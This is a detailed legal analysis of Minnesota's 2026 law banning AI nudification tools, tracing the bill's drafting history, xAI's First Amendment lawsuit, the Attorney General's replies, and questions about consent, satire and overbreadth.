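# Free-speech and civil-liberties objections to Erin Maye Quade's ban on AI nudification tools

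## What the bill bans and how its text changed

Nudification means altering or generating an image so that it realistically appears to show an identifiable person's intimate part that was not shown in the original. In February 2025 Erin Maye Quade, a Democratic state senator in Minnesota, introduced a bill, SF 1119, to penalise companies whose websites or apps let users do this to photographs of real people. The companion bill in the state House, HF 1606, became law in May 2026 and took effect on August 1. Critics regard it as a restriction on speech, and a federal appeals court paused it on October 2, 2026, during a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Much of the dispute is about particular words in the statute, several of which legislators changed before it became law.

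The bill grew out of a case in which a man nudified photographs of women he knew. In June 2024 Molly Kelley learned that someone she considered a close family friend had used photographs from her social media to make pornographic images and videos. She was one of 80 Minnesota women he had targeted, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban*. Kelley and Megan Hurley, another of the women, put the number at about 85 in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota Senate bill targets websites where users create ‘deepfake’ porn videos* (2025). Kelley stopped going to work in person because she feared that colleagues had seen the videos. Hurley, a massage therapist, no longer felt comfortable alone at her workplace and missed two months of work.

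Police offered little help. Kelley said officers told her to ask the man politely to stop. Hurley gave the images of herself to her local police department and the FBI. She told legislators that existing law left the women "no path to justice", according to the Minnesota House's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*.

Existing law punished distribution. A 2023 Minnesota statute, which Maye Quade co-sponsored, prohibits knowingly sharing pornographic deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or videos of a real person). The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Neither law applies to someone who makes such an image but doesn't share it, and victims who suspect an image has been shared still have to prove it. Kelley told MPR News that victims sometimes lack that proof.

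By Maye Quade's account, part of the problem was enforcement. She told The Minnesota Star Tribune that a website already violates the 2023 law when it sends the finished nude back to the user, but that nobody had prosecuted on that basis. But her main argument for a new law was about timing: "Once somebody has already done it, the harm has been caused." She wanted to stop the image from being made, which meant regulating the tool.

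### The law part by part

The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72*, is now section 325E.91 of Minnesota Statutes. Its main duty falls on whoever "owns or controls" a website, application, program or other service. They must not let a user access, download or use the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf.

The ban does not make people liable merely for uploading a photograph to a nudification tool. Early coverage by the Minnesota House described a right to sue the image's creator, but the statute allows suits only against "the person who violated this section", ordinarily the owner or an advertiser. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), proposed making it a crime to nudify an image of another person. Its sponsors introduced it on May 7, 2026, the day the governor signed the ban.

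The ban also does not contain the word "knowingly", or any defence for an owner who took reasonable care. Critics therefore describe it as imposing strict liability, which does not depend on what the defendant knew or intended, or on the care it took. The statute does not define "allow", and a company might reply that it does not "allow" a use it has tried to block.

The definition of "nudify" has two conditions, and both must be met. First, someone must have altered or generated a picture or video so that it shows an intimate part that does not appear in the unaltered original, and the original must show an identifiable individual. Second, the result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual, which excludes crude collages and obvious cartoons. A person is identifiable if she or somebody else can recognise her in the picture,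 or if personal information displayed with it reveals her identity.

The ban uses the definition of "intimate part" in section 609.341, which Minnesota also uses in its law on sexual contact. The definition covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The ban has no exception for consent and applies even if no one shares the image, so it covers much more than the pornography that Kelley discovered.

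An exemption covers any service that "requires the technical skill of a user to nudify an image or video". Technical skill means the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator" who directs or shapes the output. Traditional photo-editing software seems to fall within the exemption because a user would have to paint or composite a body by hand, while a site that returns a nude at the press of a button does not. The exemption depends on the skill the tool requires, so a one-click generator would not qualify even if an artist spent a week on an image made with it. An editing program that offers both manual brushes and an automatic fill function is harder to classify.

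Unlike the rest of the ban, the advertising clause applies to every "person", not just owners. It forbids them to "advertise or promote" a service that does what the ban prohibits. Sandi Johnson of RAINN, the country's largest anti-sexual-violence organisation, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that nudification sites advertise on mainstream social media with lines such as "undress any girl you want".

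The person depicted may sue for up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish, and may also seek punitive damages, attorney fees and a court order. Minnesota courts have jurisdiction if either party lives in the state. Separately, the attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". If a man used one app eighty times, once for each of eighty women, its owner could face up to $40 million in penalties. The penalties fund services for crime victims, under arrangements that the legislature revised later in the same session (Davis and Pampuch, *Nudification technology*, 2026).

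The last operative clause leaves unchanged the protections of Section 230, the federal law that generally bars treating online services as the publisher of content that others supply. It also requires courts to read the ban consistently with federal law. The clause does not settle whether an image generated by a company's own model counts as content supplied by others.

### From SF 1119 to the enacted text

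The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), as Maye Quade introduced it on February 6, defined "nudify" in two ways, either of which was sufficient. The first covered altering an image "to reveal an intimate part not depicted in the original", whether or not the result looked real or the person was identifiable. The second covered any depiction that looked like a real, identifiable person's intimate part. Read literally, the second might have included an unaltered nude photograph. The penalty was "not less than $500,000" for each violation.

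Thirteen days later, in amendment A3, the Minnesota Senate (2025) replaced "or" with "and", so that an image had to be convincing as well as altered or generated. This was probably the most important narrowing in the bill's history. A3 also widened the bill in several ways. It replaced the introduced version's definition of "intimate part", taken from section 604.32, with the broader sexual-contact definition, which includes the groin and inner thigh. It added the words "or generated", which brought in images that software creates from scratch, and "or other service", which extended the list of products. It also added the rule against nudifying on a user's behalf and the clause on jurisdiction. But it limited the right to sue to people depicted in the images, where the original had offered it to any individual "injured by a violation".

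A Minnesota Senate (2025) draft from the same afternoon moved the phrase "identifiable individual" into the first part, so that the original picture had to show a real person. The draft still set the penalty as a minimum.

On March 28, 2025, the Senate's Judiciary and Public Safety Committee recommended a full rewrite. The Minnesota Senate (2025) text replaced the minimum penalty with a maximum, "not in excess of $500,000", so that a court could fit the amount to the case, and directed the money to victim services. It also limited the ban to a service "that creates, generates, or edits images or videos", which would have excluded, for example, an app store that merely carries a nudification app. The first engrossment (the official reprint that incorporates a committee's changes), published in April, had the same wording. The measure did not become law that year.

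Work resumed in the House in February 2026, with Representative Jessica Hanson as chief author of HF 1606. The first replacement text, labelled DE1 (Minnesota House, 2026), added the advertising ban and the Section 230 clause to HF 1606. It omitted the Senate's limit to services that create, generate or edit images, and no later version restored it. DE1 instead added a third requirement to the definition of "nudify", that the intimate part come from artificial intelligence or another automated process "without substantial human intervention".

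This AI limb lasted about three weeks. A second replacement, the Minnesota House (2026) draft DE2 of February 26, substituted the technical-skill exemption for it, and the House Commerce committee adopted DE2 on March 10. Both provisions aim to leave human craft alone, but the AI limb concerned how a particular image was made, while the exemption concerns what a service requires of its users. Because it is an exemption, the company would probably have to raise and prove it. Without the AI limb, a law commonly described as a ban on AI nudification does not mention AI.

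The last substantive change added a definition of "identifiable individual", which is absent from the first engrossment of HF 1606 but appears in the second, the Minnesota Legislature's *H. F. No. 1606* (2026). Between the two, the House Judiciary committee adopted amendment A2, as the Minnesota House's *Judiciary Finance and Civil Law Committee Minutes* (2026) show. The second engrossment has the same wording as the enacted law. The definition gives companies more certainty about a phrase the bill had left open. It also helps plaintiffs, since a woman's recognition of herself is enough to make her identifiable.

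The written record contains no statement that legislators made any of these changes to answer a constitutional objection. Senate counsel Premo (2025) summarised the March rewrite in *S.F. No. 1119* without giving a constitutional reason for it. The Minnesota House's *Commerce Finance and Policy Committee Minutes* (2026) for March 10 list the motion to adopt DE2 and its result, but no reason for the change. Such minutes omit most of what members say, so the lack of a stated reason is weak evidence about motive.

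Legislators had heard the objection. Three weeks before the March 2025 rewrite, Jane Kirtley, a professor of media law at the University of Minnesota, warned in The Minnesota Star Tribune that the First Amendment protects many depictions of nudity. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also raised the First Amendment in a letter among the Minnesota House (2026) committee papers, though it supported HF 1606. The group approved of the bill's civil penalties and its focus on the website or software owner, which avoided "criminalizing individuals for what could be considered free speech". Both features were in the bill when it was introduced, so the letter does not explain any amendment. The exemption's reference to "artistic skill" suggests some concern for expression, but that is an inference from the wording.

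### Passage

The House passed HF 1606 on April 23, 2026, by 132 votes to 1. According to the Minnesota House's *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*, the lone opponent, Republican Drew Roach of Farmington, called the material "disgusting" and "vile" but argued that the bill would "attack a software, a manufacturer" when the state should pursue the people who misuse it. He also said it would do nothing about someone who knows how to nudify a picture unaided. Neither objection was based on free speech. Hanson replied that creating the content was the root cause, and that the state does go after perpetrators, but the law was too weak to catch many of them.

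Roach's complaint has some merit as a description of the statute, which does not restrict users and exempts skilled manual work. It is less convincing as a prediction. The man in Kelley's case used photographs of about eighty women, and an automated tool makes it much easier to work at that scale.

The Senate then passed HF 1606 on April 29 by a vote of 65 to 0. A day earlier, a Senate committee had reported the bill with an amendment to substitute the language of SF 1119, but senators removed that amendment on the floor and passed the House text, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. SF 1119 went no further. Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 on May 7, 2026.

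### Legal terms

The constitutional arguments over the ban distinguish content-based laws, which apply to speech because of what it says or shows, from content-neutral laws. The two kinds usually face different tests, and which test applies often decides a case. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, an easier test under which the law must serve a substantial interest and not burden speech substantially more than necessary.

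A law is void for overbreadth if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. It can be challenged as vague if it does not tell people clearly enough what it forbids. A facial challenge attacks the law in general, while an as-applied challenge attacks its use against one party. A challenger may also ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order suspending enforcement while the lawsuit proceeds.

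## Whether banning a tool restricts speech

In March 2025, weeks before a Senate committee rewrote SF 1119, two scholars of AI law said the bill was too broad to survive a court challenge. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence thought limiting it to images of real children might help, because the First Amendment generally does not protect such images, though the bill could still conflict with Section 230. Wayne Unger of Quinnipiac University School of Law asked for "a lot more clarity" and a narrower definition of nudification. Maye Quade replied that the bill was on solid constitutional ground because it regulated conduct, not speech. Insurance Journal published their comments in an Associated Press story, *Minnesota Bill Aims to Combat Sexually Explicit, AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2025).

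Legislators later met part of Unger's request by narrowing the definition and adding the technical-skill exemption. But the ban still covers images of adults, many of which the First Amendment may protect. If Maye Quade was right that the ban regulates only conduct, the free-speech case against it largely disappears, but if it restricts speech, the state has to justify it under one of the two levels of scrutiny.

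### xAI's argument

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. Its 38-page complaint did not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of AI-generated nudes of real people without their consent, as Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, reported. The company's objection was that the ban "extends far beyond that goal".

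xAI argues that pictures and videos are speech, whatever software produces them. It relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court said it makes no difference whether a law applies to creating, distributing or consuming speech. On that reading, the First Amendment protects making an image as well as publishing it, which matters because the ban applies even if the image never leaves the user's phone.

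In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax burdened the press by burdening its materials, even though it did not mention any article or opinion. xAI argues that a penalty on an image generator burdens the images in the same way.

Finally, the company says the ban is content-based. A user can ask Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, for softer lighting or a more dramatic landscape without exposing the company to a penalty. The company is liable only if the picture shows an intimate part. If that makes the law content-based, strict scrutiny applies.

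### Whether a tool's function is speech

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison argues that the ban regulates "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature" and that a feature does not express anything. He made this argument on August 14 in his office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

This argument relies mostly on three appeals court decisions. In *Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc was not. In *Green* (2024), another court reasoned similarly about the federal law against breaking digital locks, and compared selling the means to break them to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops. In *Defense Distributed* (2026), a third court held that code for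 3D-printed guns was not expressive.

These decisions establish that a company cannot escape regulation merely because its product is software, but they are weaker guides to a tool whose function is to make pictures. A decryption program gives access to an existing film, whatever its content, and a gun file produces a gun. Minnesota, by contrast, forbids the nudification function because of the picture it produces.

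Ellison has a better point in the technical-skill exemption. The same image can be lawful when someone makes it by hand in Photoshop and unlawful when a generator makes it in seconds, which suggests that the legislature was regulating a method. That would be a strong reply if Minnesota restricted automatic image generation for every subject, but the ban restricts it for only one. Similarly, a city can limit loudspeakers on a residential street, but a rule against loudspeakers only for political speeches would also be a rule about speech.

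Maye Quade and Representative Jessica Hanson, the chief House author, have defended the ban on the broader ground that the technology has no proper use. Maye Quade told the Associated Press that it was "harmful by its very nature". In the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Hanson responded to the lawsuit by calling nudification "an indefensible tool of AI" but did not address the constitutional claim. Ellison made the same argument in legal terms, saying the technology is too closely tied to unlawful uses to count as having legitimate ones.

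The evidence supports the ban's defenders on sites built to undress people. RAINN (2025) told senators that half the nudifying applications in one study let users put the victim into sexual scenes. General image generators are a harder case, and the answer depends on what counts as the tool. Ellison's office, citing a company declaration about an "image-editing feature", says xAI has admitted that it can selectively disable the nudification technology. If that feature is image editing as a whole, switching it off would also remove edits that Minnesota isn't trying to forbid.

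### Whose speech is at stake

Ellison argues that the court should first find that xAI has no speech of its own in the case. The company calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product", and describes the output as "images and videos that users create". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says *Minneapolis Star* is different because the company challenging the tax in that case was a newspaper, which was itself speaking.

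xAI's wording is awkward for it here, although it may help elsewhere, since Section 230 protects a company only for content that others supply. The newspaper distinction is less damaging than it looks. It bears on who may sue. It does not show that the burden on speech is absent, because a tax collected from ink manufacturers would have raised the cost of printing a newspaper too.

Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar who was then about to join the University of Minnesota's law faculty, thinks it is unsettled who holds the right to free speech here. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, an interview from the week of the lawsuit, he said it could be the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the image. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to express it.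 Kosseff said that companies do have First Amendment rights in expressive technology, and guessed that courts would weigh the interests of all three, probably after several years of litigation.

The remaining question is whether xAI can assert its users' rights. A plaintiff ordinarily cannot sue on behalf of other people. Overbreadth claims are an exception, but the plaintiff's interests must be consistent with those of the people whose rights it asserts. Ellison says xAI fails this test because it bans users who nudify real people and has even taken users to court, which puts its interests in opposition to theirs.

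This argument is convincing about a man who makes pornography of his neighbours, but xAI is defending the rights of users who want images that the ban covers and the company allows. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, xAI's policies forbid nude or sexualised images of real people without their consent, so a woman who nudifies a photograph of herself would break the ban but not the company's rules.

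There may not be many such users, however. xAI said in January 2026 that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in bikinis, underwear and other revealing clothing. The company declaration that Ellison cites describes a prohibition on "nudifying real persons" that, as quoted, has no exception for consent. Blocking these edits more thoroughly for everyone weakens xAI's claim to represent the people who want them.

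Ellison repeated the standing argument in a motion to dismiss the whole case, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). If the court accepted that argument, xAI's overbreadth claim would end without a ruling on whether the ban is constitutional. Ellison argues that nothing prevents users from suing for themselves. If so, a satirist or an artist could raise the same question in a later case.

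### Judging the law by the image

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison maintains that even if xAI may sue and the ban does affect speech, the law is content-neutral because its purpose is to prevent harm, not to suppress an idea. It does not distinguish between nudifying politicians and nudifying pop stars. His office also cites Supreme Court decisions holding that nudity is not inherently expressive, and *City of Austin* (2022), which said that a rule may require some evaluation of speech and still be neutral.

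Nobody can identify a violation without looking at the picture, which makes the ban harder for the state to defend. In *City of Austin*, an inspector had to read a sign to learn whether it advertised something located elsewhere, but its message did not otherwise matter. Under the ban, most of the violation depends on what the image shows, because a court has to ask what part of the body is visible, whether the person is recognisable and whether the result looks real.

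The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law that is content-based on its face faces strict scrutiny, even if the government's purpose is good. Minnesota's ban treats politicians and pop stars alike, which shows that it does not favor a viewpoint, but a law can still be content-based if it singles out a subject. The nude-dancing cases are also an imperfect fit, because they allowed governments to address a venue's effects on its surroundings, whereas a nudified photograph causes harm through what it appears to show.

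Ellison's office sometimes describes the law in the same terms as xAI does. It opens its memorandum by saying that the measure "bans AI-generated sexual images". Later it argues that the ban exempts parody because nobody could reasonably take a parody as a statement of fact. That is a judgment about what an image communicates. xAI has the stronger argument on this point, and a court that reaches the question will probably find the ban content-based.

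A court applying strict scrutiny would not necessarily strike down the ban. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied that test to the state's law against distributing private sexual images and upheld the law. That statute applied only to people who intentionally shared an image and knew, or should have known, that the person in it did not consent. The nudification ban has neither limit, so *Casillas* does not establish that it would survive.

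### Less restrictive alternatives

xAI names two less restrictive laws that already exist: Minnesota's law against distributing deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after someone reports it. The US Justice Department made a related argument on August 18 in a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government comment without joining a case. As The Next Web reported, the department took no side on the injunction. It said that federal law already addresses the same conduct more narrowly, because it requires knowledge, applies to adults only when they have not consented and exempts matters of public concern.

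Ellison's main reply is that these laws come too late, because they limit the harm instead of preventing it. He argues that the injury to dignity and privacy occurs when the tool makes the image, whether or not anyone else sees it.

Ellison says that xAI accepts the state's interest as compelling, but in the passage he quotes, xAI acknowledges only a "legitimate interest" in prohibiting the *dissemination* of such images without consent. xAI argues that creating an image and distributing it involve different interests. If a court agrees, the state will have to prove that private creation does enough harm to justify the ban.

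Ellison also argues that dissemination happens anyway, because Grok Imagine delivers each finished image to the user who asked for it. This argument helps establish an injury but weakens the claim that existing law is inadequate. Maye Quade had made much the same argument about nudification websites under the 2023 distribution law, and if both are right, Minnesota could already pursue some of the tools' owners. In those cases, the new law would add liability without proof of knowledge.

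The practical objections to relying on existing law are stronger. Somebody has to find the image and report it, and a prosecutor needs a suspect whom a Minnesota court can reach. More than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is, according to *MN HF 1606 RAINN Written Testimony March 26, 2026* (Johnson, 2026). Molly Kelley and the other women knew who the perpetrator was, but no law prohibited what he had done. Their case therefore supports punishing people who create such images, but it is weaker evidence that the state had to regulate the tool.

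The scale of the problem favours acting against the tool. More than 24 million people used nudification apps in a single month, according to RAINN's material for legislators. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* cites xAI's figures from its suit against a user: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and at least 244 arrests in 2026. xAI offers these figures as proof that it enforces its rules, while Ellison offers them as proof that enforcement after the fact does not work. There was roughly one arrest for every 300 reports, but that ratio may overstate the failure, since investigations take time and several reports can concern one person. The center deals with the exploitation of children, so the reports reveal little about images of adults.

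Ellison relies on *Grokster* (2005), a Supreme Court case about file-sharing software that people used to copy music and films, to argue that a state may target a tool's provider. The Court observed that when many people use a product to infringe copyright, suing each of them may be impossible, and the distributor may be the only practical target. But the distributors in *Grokster* faced liability because they had promoted the infringing use. The decision therefore fits a site that advertises that it can undress women much better than a general-purpose generator whose owner forbids nudification. Johnson compared the ban to Minnesota's restrictions on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. That comparison also supports acting against the supplier, although nobody uses those chemicals to express anything.

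xAI's more serious alternatives also operate at the source. At a hearing on August 19 its lawyer, Robert Dunn, said that Minnesota could concentrate on consent and distribution, and could add a safe harbour for platforms that act in good faith. Texas already has a narrower law of this general kind. An owner there is liable for a nudified image if it knew that the person had not consented, or if it fails to remove the image promptly after learning of it, Levy and Ortutay reported.

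Ellison's point about acting before the harm occurs does not rule out a tool ban with a consent exception. RAINN told legislators that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were non-consensual, sexually explicit and of women. That figure could support banning the tools outright, but it also means that a ban limited to non-consensual images would cover nearly all the harm. The state's best argument against the exception is that software cannot easily verify consent, because a man who would nudify eighty women without asking them would also falsely claim that he had asked.

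A safe harbour also raises the question of how much effort should count as good faith. Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble told the court that terms of service are not enough, and noted that xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users. But a safe harbour could require effective blocking instead of a written policy, and the state has not yet fully explained why that would work less well than liability without fault.

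Dunn also said that legislators had not weighed the free-speech problems before passing the ban. The first House hearing in 2026 gives this some support. The three witnesses on the agenda (Minnesota House, 2026) were all women the same man had targeted, and the committee ran out of time before members could discuss the bill. Other committees considered the bill later, so this hearing is weak evidence about the whole legislature.

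SF 5271, a separate Minnesota Senate bill from May 2026, would punish the user instead of the tool's owner. Intentionally nudifying an image of another person, while knowing or having reason to know that the person did not consent, would be a felony punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $4,000, or both. The bill uses the ban's definition of "nudify" but has no technical-skill exemption, so it would also apply to someone who made the image by hand.

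SF 5271 is easier to defend than the ban in that it requires intent and leaves consenting adults alone. It would also have covered what happened to Kelley, whether or not the man shared the images. But it would do little for a victim who cannot identify the perpetrator. And although it could restrict less speech overall than the ban, it could burden individual speakers more, because it would threaten them with prison over pictures they may never have shown to anyone.

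### Where scholars and advocacy groups stand

Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments overall, for four reasons: the ban applies regardless of what the company knew or tried to prevent, its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, it can cover satire of public officials, and it doesn't take consent into account. He thought the last was probably the most important. He also called the law's aim noble and thought Minnesota was in a stronger position than California, where a court had largely blocked restrictions on deceptive election deepfakes. California was regulating political speech, while restrictions on intimate images are easier to justify.

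Not all civil-liberties groups oppose the ban. The ACLU of Minnesota supported HF 1606, which, unlike SF 5271, does not punish individual users, but it took that position in February 2026, before the House settled the final wording. The summary in the group's *HF 1606* (2026) describes nudification tools as a means of making "non-consensual explicit deepfake content", a narrower category than the statute covers.

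FIRE, a national free-speech organisation, had a similar concern about censorship but took a different view of technology bans, though it was writing about AI bills in other states. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argued that the Supreme Court has never allowed a broad ban on a technology that would stifle protected speech merely because people might misuse it. FIRE urged legislators to enforce existing laws first. Its main example was a failed North Dakota bill against nearly all deceptive deepfakes made without consent. Minnesota's ban covers a much smaller class of images, so FIRE's objection applies less strongly to it.

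Industry groups have raised similar objections to related bills. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote to California legislators on behalf of TechNet and others, warning that the Digital Dignity Act could put AI developers, as intermediaries, in "an untenable position". NetChoice (2026), which represents internet companies, opposed a Minnesota bill on chatbot liability five days before the Senate passed the nudification ban. It predicted that strict liability and vague standards would lead companies to censor too much or withdraw useful tools. xAI later told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

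## How much lawful imagery the ban covers

To avoid the ban's penalties, a company has to refuse some requests for pictures that are neither pornographic nor unwelcome to the person in them. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in an August 2026 column for Reason that sided with xAI, gave the example of people who ask an AI service for a picture of themselves in a bikini. xAI's overbreadth claim rests on cases like this, so its strength depends on whether the ban covers them and how significant they are relative to the abuse that Minnesota may forbid.

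### Body parts seen in public

The ban's list of intimate parts comes from a law about touching. It includes the inner thigh and the "breast of a human being", which covers men's chests as well as women's. The list suits a law about touching, because an unwanted hand on someone's thigh is a violation whatever they are wearing. It is very broad for pictures, because people show their thighs, and men their chests, at the beach. An AI image that replaces a man's suit with swimming trunks may show two of the listed parts that the original did not.

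Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison's office compared a competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whom software puts into one, and said the ban "only reaches the latter", although it could have argued for a narrower reading. On this view, the law protects people from exposure they did not choose, even if the image doesn't show them naked.

That description of the injury is fair, since a woman may be humiliated if her colleagues use AI to show her in a bikini, even if she wears one every summer. But the injury depends on her not having chosen the picture, and the ban also applies when she makes it herself.

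Ellison argues, as a fallback, that the Minnesota Supreme Court could still narrow the definition, and that the federal court should ask it to do so if state law is unclear. Many of xAI's examples would fall outside the ban if the state court excluded men's chests and bare thighs. Until then, companies would have to go by the existing wording.

### Consent and self-portraits

The ban has no exception for consent. According to xAI's complaint, when Maye Quade heard in committee that her bill covered consensual images, she replied, "that is intentional".

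xAI dates the hearing to February 19, 2026, which is probably a year too late. Senate counsel Premo prepared a summary of SF 1119 on February 18, 2025, and Senate records show the Judiciary Committee taking up the bill the next day. A House committee heard HF 1606 on February 19, 2026, which may explain the mistake. Legislators changed the bill in other ways after the 2025 hearing, but they never added a consent exception, so her answer still fits the law.

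Ellison replies that consenting adults do not need the technology, because a woman who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and her partner can ask her for one. He relies again on *Green*, the digital-locks case, in which the challengers imagined a teacher who wanted to unlock a DVD to show part of it in class. The court was not persuaded, because the teacher could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button.

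The comparison works for someone who only wants a nude photograph. It works less well for a painter who wants to see herself at eighty, since no camera can take that picture. Some people may also prefer a synthetic image because they do not want a real one to exist, and Ellison's alternative would require them to undress for a camera.

A consenting subject is unlikely to sue and would have few damages to claim, but the attorney general can seek penalties without a complaint from her. RAINN told legislators that, in one study, fewer than half of nudification apps asked whether the subject had consented. That finding supports requiring companies to ask about consent at least as well as it supports a ban that applies regardless of consent.

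### A shirtless politician

One of xAI's examples is a satirical image that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. A user might upload an official portrait of him in a suit, and Grok Imagine could return a photorealistic picture of him flexing shirtless.

The bare chest probably counts as an intimate part that the portrait did not show. A court could decide that "breast" means only a woman's breast, but the borrowed definition has no such limit, and Ellison did not propose one. The politician is certainly identifiable, because other people can recognise his face. The ban has no exception for public figures.

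Realism is harder to judge. The ban applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part "belongs to the identifiable individual", even if they know the event never happened. A picture that gives an unathletic man enormous muscles is lawful because nobody would think the chest was his, but one that gives him a believable paunch may violate the ban, even though every viewer knows he never entered a strongman contest. xAI raises the same problem with an image, described by Gizmodo, of Illinois governor JB Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, which is obviously a joke but might still show bodies that look like theirs.

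The technical-skill exemption does not apply, because xAI says it designed Grok Imagine "so that anyone can use it". The ban therefore probably covers the image if the chest is believable.

Ellison has given two answers about satire that are hard to reconcile. On July 31, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office opposed a temporary restraining order in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), where it said the ban "implicitly" exempts parody and satire. In a filing two weeks later, in August, it said the ban "fully exempts" them. But in that same filing it said the strongman picture is acceptable "so long as it is generated without the use of automatic tools", and suggested Photoshop because people could more easily identify the results as fake.

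If the ban fully exempted satire, the choice of tool would not matter. The two statements are consistent only if the ban exempts just satire that looks fake, so that satirists who want a realistic picture have to make it by hand. That exemption would be much narrower than the one Ellison describes. It is also unclear why a nude image made by a skilled Photoshop user would be less realistic.

For the parody exemption, Ellison cites *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's separate law against election deepfakes. The district court concluded that a similar realism test keeps parody outside that law, and the appeals court declined to block the law in February 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reported. Maye Quade, one of that law's authors, has explained the test the same way. She told CBS News that a clip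 of Governor Tim Walz with his arms spinning off his body would be allowed because any reasonable person would see it was fictional, according to LegalReader.

The election law punishes people who spread a video, so a court can consider its title, its caption and where it appeared. But a company violates the nudification ban when its software makes the picture, before the user has captioned or posted it. Much satire depends on that context. Brown's column mentions a *South Park* video of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert, which viewers recognise as a joke partly because they know the programme.

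In *Motion for Leave Amicus Rehearing and Proposed Brief* (2026), outside groups asked the appeals court to reconsider *Kohls*. They objected that judges were narrowing state laws when deciding who could sue, instead of asking whether the law arguably covered what the speaker wanted to say. If a federal court also read Minnesota's ban narrowly, that might reassure satirists, but state courts would not have to follow that reading. Ellison's assurance would not stop a politician from suing over a picture either.

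### Art, medicine and private images

xAI also complains that the ban has no exception for images with political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value. Ellison answers that people can still create such images with their own skill. That leaves a real alternative for an artist who can paint or composite a body, but not much of one for a teacher or reporter who cannot.

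The ban would probably have a small effect on medicine. A surgeon who wants to show a patient the likely result of an operation would often start with a photograph of the bare area, and the ban does not apply if the original already shows the intimate part. But software that previews a reconstruction after a mastectomy adds a realistic breast that the original photograph did not show. Read literally, the ban covers that software even if the patient consents, unless using it requires enough skill.

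Ellison argues that making the picture is itself an injury, even if nobody shares it. Testimony from Jessica Guistolise, whom the man in Molly Kelley's case also targeted, gives that argument some support. She told a House committee that when she goes out to dinner she wonders "who knows that I am one of them?", which helps explain how a victim can suffer without knowing who has seen an image.

Her evidence strongly supports restricting images made without consent, but it does not help Ellison justify restricting self-portraits. If a woman nudifies her own photograph and keeps the result to herself, the tool has disseminated the image only to her, and she has suffered none of the injuries he describes.

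### Companies that try to block misuse

Senator Michael Kreun asked Maye Quade in committee about companies that use their best efforts to prevent nudification. According to xAI, she did not answer directly. Under the enacted law, a company that blocks nearly every prohibited request can still be liable for the few that succeed.

xAI's complaint calculates that 10 images could cost a company $5 million, and 100,000 images $50 billion. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that a court imposes the maximum penalty every time and counts each image as one violation. The statute counts accesses, downloads and uses instead. One session that produced ten pictures might count as a single use, while a picture that someone generated and then downloaded might count twice.

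Even so, 100,000 images is a plausible number for a large service. In testimony to legislators, RAINN cited an estimate that Grok's image-editing feature produced 190 photorealistic sexualised images a minute in its first 11 days. At that rate, users worldwide would make 100,000 in less than nine hours. Not all of those images would meet Minnesota's definition, and a judge could set much lower penalties. But a company deciding whether to offer a feature has to consider the worst case, and Kosseff said xAI's position was that it had no business case for offering the technology in Minnesota on those terms.

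xAI's legal argument relies on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for making a threat unless the speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would find it threatening. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, but without a mental-state requirement, people would also hold back lawful speech for fear that a court would misjudge it. The company says the ban has the same effect on image generators.

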